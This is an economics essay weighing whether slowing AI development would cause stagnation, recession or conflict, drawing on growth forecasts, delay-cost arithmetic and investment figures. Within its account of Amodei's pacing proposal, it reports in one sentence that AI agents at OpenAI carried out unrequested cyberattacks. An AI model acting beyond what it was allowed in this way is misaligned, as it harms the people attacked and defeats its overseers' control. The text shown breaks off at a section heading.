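# Is Economic Stagnation a Real Cost of Slowing AI Development?

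## The argument that slowing AI leads to stagnation and conflict

People who want to slow AI development mostly cite safety. They fear that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. Opponents reply that delay does harm too, including political harm. They argue that slower AI means slower economic growth, and that people in an economy that does not grow start to treat one another as rivals for a fixed amount of wealth, which feeds extremism, unstable government and war. Those who make this stagnation argument consider it a strong reason not to slow down.

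The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a short version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The working paper is about when to launch superintelligence (roughly, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task) for the sake of people alive today. Most of it is devoted to a timing model that usually favours short delays. Near the end, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The eighth is that a pause could bring on a recession, spread pessimism and lower people's hopes, leading them to see life as a "zero-sum battle" over scarce resources and turn to conflict and tribalism. Bostrom gives this item two sentences, with no evidence and no estimate of how likely or severe the effect would be. He does call the list brief and says that a full policy analysis is outside the paper's scope, so it is fairest to read the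 item as a hypothesis that the paper does not test.

Several of the other thirteen items also end in conflict, but not through the economy. A push for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race between states. Parties to a treaty could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Campaigning could radicalise some people and polarise the rest, and AI companies could become defensive and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom also worries that enforcement might need a control apparatus with totalitarian leanings, and that work could move underground, to less careful countries, or into the military through a national-security exemption. A pause might come too early and use up public patience. If warnings went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them might lose credibility. Clumsy rules might produce paperwork instead of safety. The world would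 wait longer for advanced AI that could reduce other dangers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends, or the pause might never end. Bostrom also allows for good side effects, such as more money for safety research. Evidence about growth bears on the eighth item but not on most of the others, because a treaty dispute or a radicalised protest movement could happen in a booming economy.

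### An idea older than the AI debate

The belief that growth keeps the peace is older than its use in defending AI. The economist Benjamin Friedman devoted a book to it in 2005, and it has been common in Silicon Valley for well over a decade. In March 2013, more than two years before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman argued in *Growth and Government* that democracy stops working without growth. He reasons that voters back whatever will most improve their own lives. While the economy grows, everyone's life can improve at once. When it does not, he argues, one voter can gain only at another's expense, so the country breaks into factions. Altman thinks autocracies would suffer less from this, "right up until the revolution".

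Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that an economy that fails to grow slides into "zero-sum thinking, internal fighting, degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". He recognises three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also attacks any slowing of AI, but on the separate ground that people will die whom AI could have saved. Andreessen never joins the two passages into one argument, but a reader can easily combine them into the full stagnation argument.

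Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, comes closest to connecting the claim that slowing AI leads to stagnation with the claim that stagnation leads to conflict. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he repeats his long-held thesis that progress outside computing has been slow since the 1970s. He says that if society has no source of growth other than AI, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". Thiel blames the long slowdown partly on fear. He argues that nuclear weapons made people wonder where science was heading, and that a delayed reaction produced decades of regulation and caution. If he is right, rich countries have already gone through something like a technological slowdown, for reasons that resemble today's worries about AI. He describes the consequences most plainly in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*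 (2026), where he says that many problems get worse in a society where people can only get ahead by taking from each other. An earlier profile in UnHerd quotes him as saying that zero growth would "derange our institutions", because most of them depend on growth and start to lie when it stops.

*The Engine of Progress*, a post on the Progress Forum (a discussion site for people who study and promote economic progress), argues much as Bostrom does that if growth stops, people end up competing for a limited set of resources. All of these writers reason from assumptions about how people behave. Altman adds some figures on the American economy, which turn out to be weak support, and Thiel points to rising inequality, but none of them measures whether people who live through slow growth become more hostile.

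### The six premises

For the argument to count against slowing AI, all of the following have to hold.

1. Slowing AI lowers economic growth by a noticeable amount.
2. Lower growth makes people more prone to zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to come at another's cost, and less tolerant of outsiders.
3. Those attitudes destabilise governments, by helping extremists to win votes, by bringing governments down outside the normal rules, or by breaking democracy itself.
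4. They also raise the risk of war, within countries or between them.
5. Growth from AI would have prevented this.
6. The resulting harm is large when set beside the safety that slowing down would buy.

The argument needs slowing AI to lead to only one of two harms, instability or war, but every other step must hold, so doubts about each step compound. Suppose someone gives each of four steps a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are: that slowing AI lowers growth noticeably, that lower growth breeds zero-sum thinking, that zero-sum thinking leads to instability or war, and that growth from AI would have prevented it. The chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely, although a 24 percent chance of contributing to a major war would be a serious matter. The size of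 each effect also matters. If each one is real but weak, slowing AI would have very little effect on instability or war.

People who make the argument give the fifth premise the least attention, and it may be the easiest to challenge. On Altman's account, growth eases rivalry because everybody can gain together, but growth from AI might not work that way. In the same Spectator interview, Thiel says that AI is probably more of a substitute for human labour than a complement to it, that a few companies may capture much of the return, and that it "will have a zero sum feel to a lot of people". So Thiel, who most wants the growth, expects it to produce some of the attitude that growth is supposed to cure. His Harvard interviewer pressed a related objection, that innovation destroys old jobs and businesses and the people who lose them organise against the system. On that theory, which goes back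 to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, fast growth itself is destabilising. Thiel answered that technology is no panacea, and returned to the harm that stagnation does.

### Stagnation, recession and forgone growth

Bostrom writes about a recession, and Andreessen about an economy that has stopped growing. Most proposals to slow AI would not directly cause either. To illustrate the difference, suppose a country has an average income of $50,000 a year.

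Stagnation means years in which average living standards rise little or not at all. An average income of $50,000, for example, would still be about $50,000 after ten years of stagnation.

In a recession, total output falls for months to a few years. If output drops by 4 percent, roughly as it did in the United States between late 2007 and mid-2009, an average income of $50,000 falls to $48,000 and then normally recovers.

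Forgone growth is growth that a policy prevented. Suppose the average income starts at $50,000 and would grow by 3 percent a year with fast AI development, but grows by 2 percent under a policy that slows it. After ten years the average income is about $61,000 instead of about $67,200. The policy then costs the average person about $6,200 a year, a large loss, but that person still earns about $11,000 a year more than at the start.

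Altman's logic about voters applies strictly only at zero growth, when gains for some require losses for others. At 2 percent growth, everyone can have 2 percent more. He extends the claim to economies with "very little growth" by adding that people notice how fast their lives are improving more than how good their lives are. If so, a fall from 3 percent to 2 percent might sour the public mood. Only observation can settle whether people do feel this way.

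Forgone growth might support the argument in two other ways. The first is through disappointed hopes, which Bostrom mentions alongside the recession. Nobody can see the income they would have had, but a public that has spent years hearing about AI-driven abundance might resent a government that postpones it. The second is that growth without AI could be close to zero. Andreessen leans toward this view. In a podcast conversation published as Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen*, he discusses why AI is arriving at the right moment to offset shrinking populations and declining productivity. If he is right about the underlying trend, then taking AI away leaves stagnation in the full sense, and studies of stagnant economies apply directly. If rich economies would keep growing at about their recent pace without AI, those studies describe a situation that a slowdown would not create. Andreessen's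 remark about populations and resources is too brief to establish that growth without AI would be close to zero.

### Four ways to slow AI

"Slowing AI" covers policies with very different economic effects. Four kinds matter here, and each has a live proposal behind it.

The mildest proposal is pacing, which limits how fast the most capable models improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei made the case for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he expects AI to accelerate growth greatly, so he accepts that there is growth to lose. He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democracies with government support, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. He argues for this now because AI has begun to speed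 up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He believes an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, turns this into principles for legislation. One is a speed limit that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model,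 it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are highly uncertain. A five-month delay to an economic transformation would mean losing roughly five months of its benefits, which seems unlikely to produce a generation of zero-sum thinkers.

A training pause is a temporary halt to building more capable models, while people continue to use existing ones. Amodei rejects it as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants something close to it. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would resume development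 as slowly as possible without losing the race. He reasons that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

A moratorium is a legal ban on a class of AI development, with or without an end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would impose one. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about human extinction from AI. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.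 The treaty would also restrict research aimed at superintelligence. Existing AI would stay in use, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Supporters argue that a superintelligence with goals of its own could wipe out humanity, that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept that risk from any other technology.

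Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not count social conflict from slow growth among its drawbacks. They think instead that rapid automation may destabilise economies and that a halt would protect against mass unemployment and geopolitical upheaval. Anyone who accepts this must reject the fifth premise.

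The last kind, slower deployment, means delaying or restricting the use of existing models. One example, from Amodei's November essay, is a government power to block both a model's release and its use inside the company if it presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own products, though he expects bitter disputes over how to use it. Of the four kinds, slower deployment would affect the economy soonest, because businesses become more productive by using models. A training pause would still let them spend years learning to use the models they have, and the main loss would come later, when better models do not arrive. A moratorium lasting decades is the only one of these proposals under which lost growth could accumulate for a generation, so the stagnation argument is strongest against it.

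### Why correlation between growth and peace proves little

Rich countries rarely have civil wars, and countries with steady growth tend to have steady governments. These correlations are not enough to establish the second, third and fourth premises, because conflict also damages economies, so growth and peace would go together even if growth did nothing for peace. Armies destroy roads and factories, and investors leave when they expect trouble. Attitudes can also affect growth. An Econlib post describes a "zero sum death spiral" in which zero-sum thinking produces bad economic policy, which produces poor growth, which produces more zero-sum thinking. If the spiral is real, growth does affect attitudes, but a simple comparison of slow-growing and fast-growing countries will overstate how much, because part of the correlation comes from the effect of attitudes on growth.

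Something else may also cause both stagnation and conflict. Honest courts and competent officials, for example, help businesses grow and help people settle disputes without violence. Thiel's remarks on inequality show how hard it is to identify the cause. He told the Harvard Salient that a large rise in American inequality has accompanied the stagnation since the 1970s, and he told the Spectator that globalisation caused the rise. Stagnation and globalisation may both have contributed, but we can't tell how much each did just from the fact that inequality rose while technological progress slowed.

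Altman's figures have the same problem. He compares a falling trendline for American growth, from just under 5 percent a year in 1950 to just under 2 percent, with the government's increasing failure to pass its budgets. Many things rise or fall over sixty years, and any two of them will seem related. His examples also fit the argument badly. The 21-day government shutdown came in the winter of 1995–96 and the 21 stopgap measures for the 2001 budget began in the autumn of 2000, both during the long American boom of the 1990s.

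Researchers get around this problem by looking for a natural experiment, a change in people's circumstances that they did not choose and that politics did not cause. Drought is the standard example. Suppose rain fails in one farming district but not in a similar one nearby, and incomes drop in the dry district. If violence then rises only there, it is hard to blame bad officials or the expectation of war, because neither causes drought. The comparison is roughly like a medical trial in which scientists randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo.

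An instrumental variable is an outside change, here the rainfall, that researchers can use to estimate how income affects conflict. In an invented example, a drought cuts incomes by 5 percent and raises the yearly chance of armed conflict from 10 percent to 12. Dividing the rise of 2 percentage points by the 5 percent fall in income gives 0.4 points for each 1 percent of income lost. Because the calculation uses only the part of the change in income that the weather caused, it excludes the effects of corrupt courts and frightened investors.

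The method depends on three conditions that a researcher can only partly check. Rain must change incomes, which is easy to confirm where most people farm but false where most people work in offices. The timing of droughts must be unrelated to politics. Rain must also affect conflict only through income, and this condition often fails. Drought may push herders onto their neighbours' land, and heavy rain may wash out the roads that soldiers use, so weather can change the amount of fighting regardless of incomes. The method then wrongly attributes these effects to income.

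Even a sound estimate applies only to the kind of change it was based on. A drought study measures how poor farmers respond when their income suddenly drops, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how office workers in a rich country would respond if their pay rose by 2 percent instead of 3.

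## How much growth a slowdown would forgo

A slowdown can forgo only the growth that AI would have brought, so the first premise depends on a forecast. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Some economists expect AI to leave that rate almost unchanged over the next decade, while a few people in the industry talk of an economy that doubles every year.

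### What forecasters expect

The highest growth estimates come mostly from people who build AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas 2026) collects several. Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" allows for 30 percent a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

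The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they doubt that the economy will keep up. They call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. They have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

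They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a textbook model, each added machine brings a smaller gain because there are only so many workers to use it, and machines that do the work themselves remove that limit. In practice, they argue, explosive growth needs five things at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shifting their money to scarce land or to services they want from a human. Someone must be able to buy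 the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. AI must also automate research so thoroughly that technological progress accelerates sharply. The cyberattack condition complicates the case against slowing AI, because careless development could also reduce growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's economists, covers most of the range. It starts from an American economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, then varies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it speeds up the work, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

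| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but growth of 10 to 15 percent, the range Amodei talks about, appears only in the scenario his company's economists label extreme. In that scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on every task it affects and creates no new tasks for people.

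Estimates from outside the industry tend to be lower. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the effect at less than 0.1 points a year over a decade, which looks dated given AI's later capabilities. The vice-president of the European Central Bank now puts it at up to 0.4 points a year in the euro area over ten years, and only if firms adopt AI quickly, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026). Financial models can give much larger numbers. Wachter and Wachter, who tie part of their model to the value of the stock market, get between 5 and 58 points of extra growth in total by 2030, and expect about 7 percent a year in the long run. These estimates vary widely, but 4.5 percent is a fair middle case and 12 percent a fair high one.

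### Why weak links hold growth back

Many economists who take AI seriously still forecast modest growth, mainly because of an idea called weak links. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, explains it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), published in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He has been on leave since the end of June to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

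Jones starts from the fact that making almost anything takes many different tasks. A company that sells phones has to design them, make the chips, gather the parts, ship the finished product and persuade people to buy it. If one step fails, excellent work on the others is worth much less. So the tasks that machines cannot yet do limit what the whole economy can produce.

A model with two kinds of work shows how strong the limit can be. Let E be the amount of work that is easy to automate and H the amount that is hard to automate, and let output be 1/(1/E + 1/H). If E and H both start at 2, output is 1. If machines then double the easy work, output rises by a third, to 1.33. If they instead multiply it by ten, output rises to 1.82. Even with infinite easy work, output only reaches 2, because it can never exceed H.

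Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this to the whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and the amount of every other task stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the gain is simply 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of GDP, which means that free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

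The gain from automating cognitive work is much larger, but it depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, making it infinitely productive raises output by a little under 20 percent. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. If σ reaches 1, output is infinite. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, reports a still more cautious figure from Jones's article, that replacing half of all inputs would add 19 percent to output. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2.

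Nobody knows σ well enough to settle the matter. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The calculation also holds the amount of all other work fixed, but office workers whose jobs disappeared would presumably move into some of that work and ease the shortage. The true gain should therefore be larger than the formula gives, though it would take time to arrive.

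Over decades, automation starts to remove the weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs, so an economy gains each time it moves a task from people to machines. Some of the new wealth pays for research, which leads to more automation. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent according to Jones's slides from a May 2026 talk. These results come from a preliminary draft. For its historical data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement."

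Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but argue about how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to this issue. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of the model, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. The research group Epoch AI added obstacles to its own model, GATE, including a pessimistic assumption that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. In its *AI and explosive growth redux*, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year once machines do 40 percent of tasks.

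The historical evidence so far supports Jones. An ordinary desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth did not speed up. But computers automated only certain kinds of mental work, and a technology that could automate all of it would have no real precedent.

Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its harms arrive sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Someone could use a superhuman programming model to attack the financial system years before AI had raised growth by much.

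### What productivity figures show

Productivity data do not yet support either side. *AI: Exponential hype meets a linear reality?* (Lisdorf, 2026) cites an Economist analysis from early this year that found American productivity growth was close to its average since 1950. This is roughly what we would expect when AI does only 1.4 percent of the country's work. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for only a few tasks.

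The statistics have problems too. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge sums companies spend on data centres, while understating the productivity gains AI spreads through other industries. Even perfect statistics would do little yet to distinguish between the three Anthropic scenarios, because GDP is almost the same in all three in mid-2026 and nearly all of the difference appears after 2027. Ordinary productivity growth this year is therefore compatible with the extreme scenario as well as the modest one.

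### The cost of a delay

Suppose an economy grows at a rate g₀ without advanced AI and at a higher rate g₁ with it. If the faster growth starts now, output after T years is today's output multiplied by exp(g₁T), where exp stands for continuous compounding. If a policy postpones the faster growth by d years, the economy spends d years growing at g₀ and the remaining T − d years growing at g₁, so today's output is multiplied by exp(g₀d + g₁(T − d)). Dividing the second result by the first gives

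exp(−(g₁ − g₀)d).

T has dropped out, so once the faster growth begins, the delayed economy stays behind by the same percentage permanently, even though its growth rate is no lower than it would have been without the delay.

If AI lifts annual growth from a baseline of 2 percent to 4.5 percent, and a policy delays this by two years, later output is about 4.9 percent lower than it would have been. A six-month delay lowers it by about 1.2 percent. If AI would have lifted growth to 12 percent, a two-year delay reduces later output by about 18 percent.

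These are large losses. A permanent loss of 4.9 percent is slightly bigger than the fall in American output between 2007 and 2009. But average income would still grow. Someone who earns the average income of $50,000 today would earn about $74,600 in ten years with the two-year delay and $78,400 without it. The delay costs far more in the 12 percent case, but that person's income would still nearly triple, to about $135,900 instead of $166,000.

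The loss can also be measured in time. A two-year wait delays reaching each level of income by about 13 months if growth would have been 4.5 percent, and by about 20 months if it would have been 12 percent.

The formula assumes that the policy only postpones the gain. A delay would cost more if it set off an investment slump. It would cost less if researchers and chipmakers kept improving their work in the meantime, so that AI arrived in a more useful form and growth was briefly faster as the economy caught up. Growth would also rise gradually rather than all at once. Even with these complications, income after a short delay would be lower than without it but would still rise.

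Some of the delays now under discussion are very short. In November Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the economic gains were also delayed by three days, the loss in the 12 percent case would be about 0.08 percent of later output, or roughly $40 a year for someone earning $50,000.

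Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, doing this throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In the 12 percent case, that delay would forgo about 0.8 percent of output. Amodei's proposed speed limit would cause a delay of up to five months by the group's estimate, which would forgo about 4 percent of output in the 12 percent case and 1 percent in the 4.5 percent case. An opponent could still object that these measures are too weak to improve safety much, since a very short delay gives researchers very little time.

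### New models and wider use of old ones

A training pause would postpone only part of the gain from AI, because much of it depends on how widely people use existing models. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even astonishing AI does nothing for the economy if nobody uses it.

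The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give a rough idea of how the gain divides between better models and wider use. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI is involved in 12 percent of all work. If AI's abilities had stopped improving in mid-2026, when it could affect 14 percent of tasks, but use had still spread to 40 percent, AI would be involved in 5.6 percent of all work, a little under half as much. If abilities had improved as in the scenario but use had stayed at 10 percent, the figure would be 3 percent. By this measure, wider use matters more than better models. In the extreme scenario, existing models account for a smaller share of AI's involvement, 8.4 percent of all work out of 30 percent.

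This division is crude. The 14 percent probably understates what current models can do, because it comes from records of how people use Claude and counts help with a task as only half a use. But firms may adopt AI partly because it keeps getting better, so stopping that improvement could also slow adoption. If existing models did provide half of a 2.5-point increase in growth, a two-year training pause would reduce later output by about 2.5 percent instead of 4.9.

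Anthropic researchers made a more optimistic estimate, reported by TIME, that the models available at the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if they spread fully through the economy within a decade. Added to a 2 percent baseline, that comes close to what Moll and Imas expect from all of AI, even without new models. But a decade is a short time for a technology to spread that far. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and firms had to reorganise their factories and offices first. If AI follows the same pattern, slower deployment puts more growth at risk in the near term than a training pause does.

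### The cost of a ban

The percentage loss from a delay stops growing once faster growth begins, but the loss from an indefinite ban keeps growing for as long as the ban lasts. The table below shows how much lower output is after different periods without the gain from AI, if growth would otherwise be 2 percent.

| Time without the gain | AI would have brought 4.5% growth | AI would have brought 12% growth |
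|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 2 years | 4.9% | 18% |
| 10 years | 22% | 63% |
| 20 years | 39% | 86% |
| 30 years | 53% | 95% |

After thirty years of a ban, an average income of $50,000 would have grown to about $91,000, compared with about $193,000 with AI and 4.5 percent growth. That generation would be 82 percent richer than its parents but would have given up more than half of its potential income. The 12 percent column is less meaningful over such long periods, since few economists expect growth that fast to last for decades.

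The table assumes that growth without AI stays at 2 percent. Some opponents of a ban would reject that assumption. They argue that AI has become the main source of new technology, so halting it would halt most progress, and an economy under a ban would stagnate in the full sense. Andreessen and Thiel lean towards this view.

Jones provides the best support for the view that losing AI could be costly even if AI never lifts growth above 2 percent. American growth has stayed near that rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Jones suggests that ideas in any given field get harder to find, and that growth would have slowed if new fields had not kept opening up, though the steady rate could also mean that no single invention matters much for growth. AI might be the latest of these fields, in which case growth would fall without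 it.

A calculation by Jones and Tonetti seems to strengthen the argument. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Korinek and colleagues assume that this productivity would grow by about 1 percent a year without AI. Removing 87 percent of that growth would leave about 0.13 percent a year.

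But a ban on advanced AI would restrict much less than that calculation assumes. Freezing automation in 1950 rules out spreadsheets, welding robots and every other machine that has taken over a new task since. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing AI in use, exempt specialised systems, and not stop factories from buying new robots. Nearly all of the automation that Jones and Tonetti measured happened without modern AI, so their result shows the value of automation in general but is little help in estimating how much automation would end if companies stopped building more capable general models.

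Korinek and colleagues also find that AI does little to speed up the discovery of new ideas by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year, compared with 1.67 percent without AI. The gain is small because research still depends on experiments and other physical work. They consider this estimate a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways better research leads to more automation. The 1.67 percent baseline is an assumption, and it relies on the country devoting a growing share of its income to research.

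A ban of a few years would therefore be unlikely to stop progress, because existing models would still be spreading and older technologies would still be improving. The effect of a ban lasting several decades is harder to judge. By then firms might have exhausted what today's AI can do, and if no other field had taken its place, growth could fall well below 2 percent. The claim that a slowdown leads to real stagnation is most plausible for a ban this long, though it depends on a guess about what people would have invented instead.

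### Two countries growing at 2 percent

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, both have an average income of $50,000 that grows by 2 percent a year. A cannot grow faster, but B could have grown by 5 percent a year and turned that down to make AI safer. After ten years, the average income in each is about $61,000, while in B it could have been about $81,400. Do people in B feel that their economy is stagnating?

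Altman's original reasoning implies that A and B should have much the same politics, because everybody in both countries can gain, and by the same amount. Two percent is also the growth rate Americans have lived with for generations. If zero-sum politics depends on the growth people actually experience, the growth B gave up has no effect on social peace.

People in B might still be angrier, because they expected more. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it, and how much time it will save. When they fed the answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. A country that grew by 2 percent would fall far short. However, the survey did not ask anyone to predict economic growth, and few people work out what their views about AI imply for GDP. Opinions also varied widely.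 About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it, and they would be unlikely to feel deprived by a slowdown.

High hopes could also lead to disappointment without any slowdown. If the public comes to expect the 15 percent growth that some industry leaders describe and gets the 4.5 percent that Moll and Imas think reasonable, many people will feel let down during a historic boom. A slowdown would give them somebody to blame, because voters in B, unlike those in A, could point to the law that held their incomes back and the politicians who passed it. How bitter voters became would depend on whether they had wanted the law in the first place and whether they believed that most households would have shared in the extra growth.

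If a third country, C, accepts the 5 percent growth that B refused, its people will be about a third richer than B's after ten years and almost 80 percent richer after twenty. People in B will then be able to see the income they gave up. Their own incomes will still be rising, but their country will be falling behind and may come to depend on C for its most important technology. Germany's digital ministry gave a similar reason for rejecting a pause in September. Business AM's *Duitsland waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to protect Europe's digital independence. This concern is more about relative power than living standards, and it applies mainly to a country that slows down alone, because no country like C would pull ahead if the leading AI powers slowed down together.

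## Whether a pause would cause a recession

Forgone growth is hard to notice, but people feel a recession within months, as they lose jobs and savings. A recession is also the harm that Bostrom names. A pause could cause one by ending a large investment boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that American spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

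### How AI investment enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it from what people buy. They add up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports because those were made abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on foreign servers and chips. Investment rises by $100 million, imports by $75 million and GDP by $25 million. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment, so it doesn't mean that the imports made the country poorer.

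This correction is large for AI. American firms such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that factories in Asia make most of them and that plants in countries such as Mexico assemble many of the servers. Furman assumes that imports account for 75 percent of the extra spending, with shares of close to 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction.

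GDP growth depends on the change in investment, not its level. Ma (2026) writes in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that the largest cloud companies expect to spend about $800 billion this year, twice last year's total, and perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The table below starts from those figures and adds two possible later years. For simplicity, it assumes that all the spending happens in the United States, that a quarter of it goes to American producers, and that the economy stays at its present size of about $33.6 trillion.

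| Yearly AI investment | Change in American production | Direct effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $400 billion to $800 billion | +$100 billion | +0.3 points |
| Rises from $800 billion to $1,000 billion | +$50 billion | +0.15 points |
| Stays at $1,000 billion | none | none |
| Falls from $1,000 billion to $900 billion | −$25 billion | −0.07 points |

In the second row, AI adds half as much to growth as before, even though spending has reached a record. In the third, AI adds nothing to growth, but the builders and electricians all still have work. Production falls only in the last row, and only slightly.

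The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the direct damage. If a quarter of the $840 billion goes to American producers, stopping every data-centre project in the country at once would reduce GDP by about 0.6 percent. GDP fell by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007–09. To cause a recession that deep, a pause would have to do most of its harm indirectly, through share prices, lending and confidence.

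### How much of American growth comes from AI

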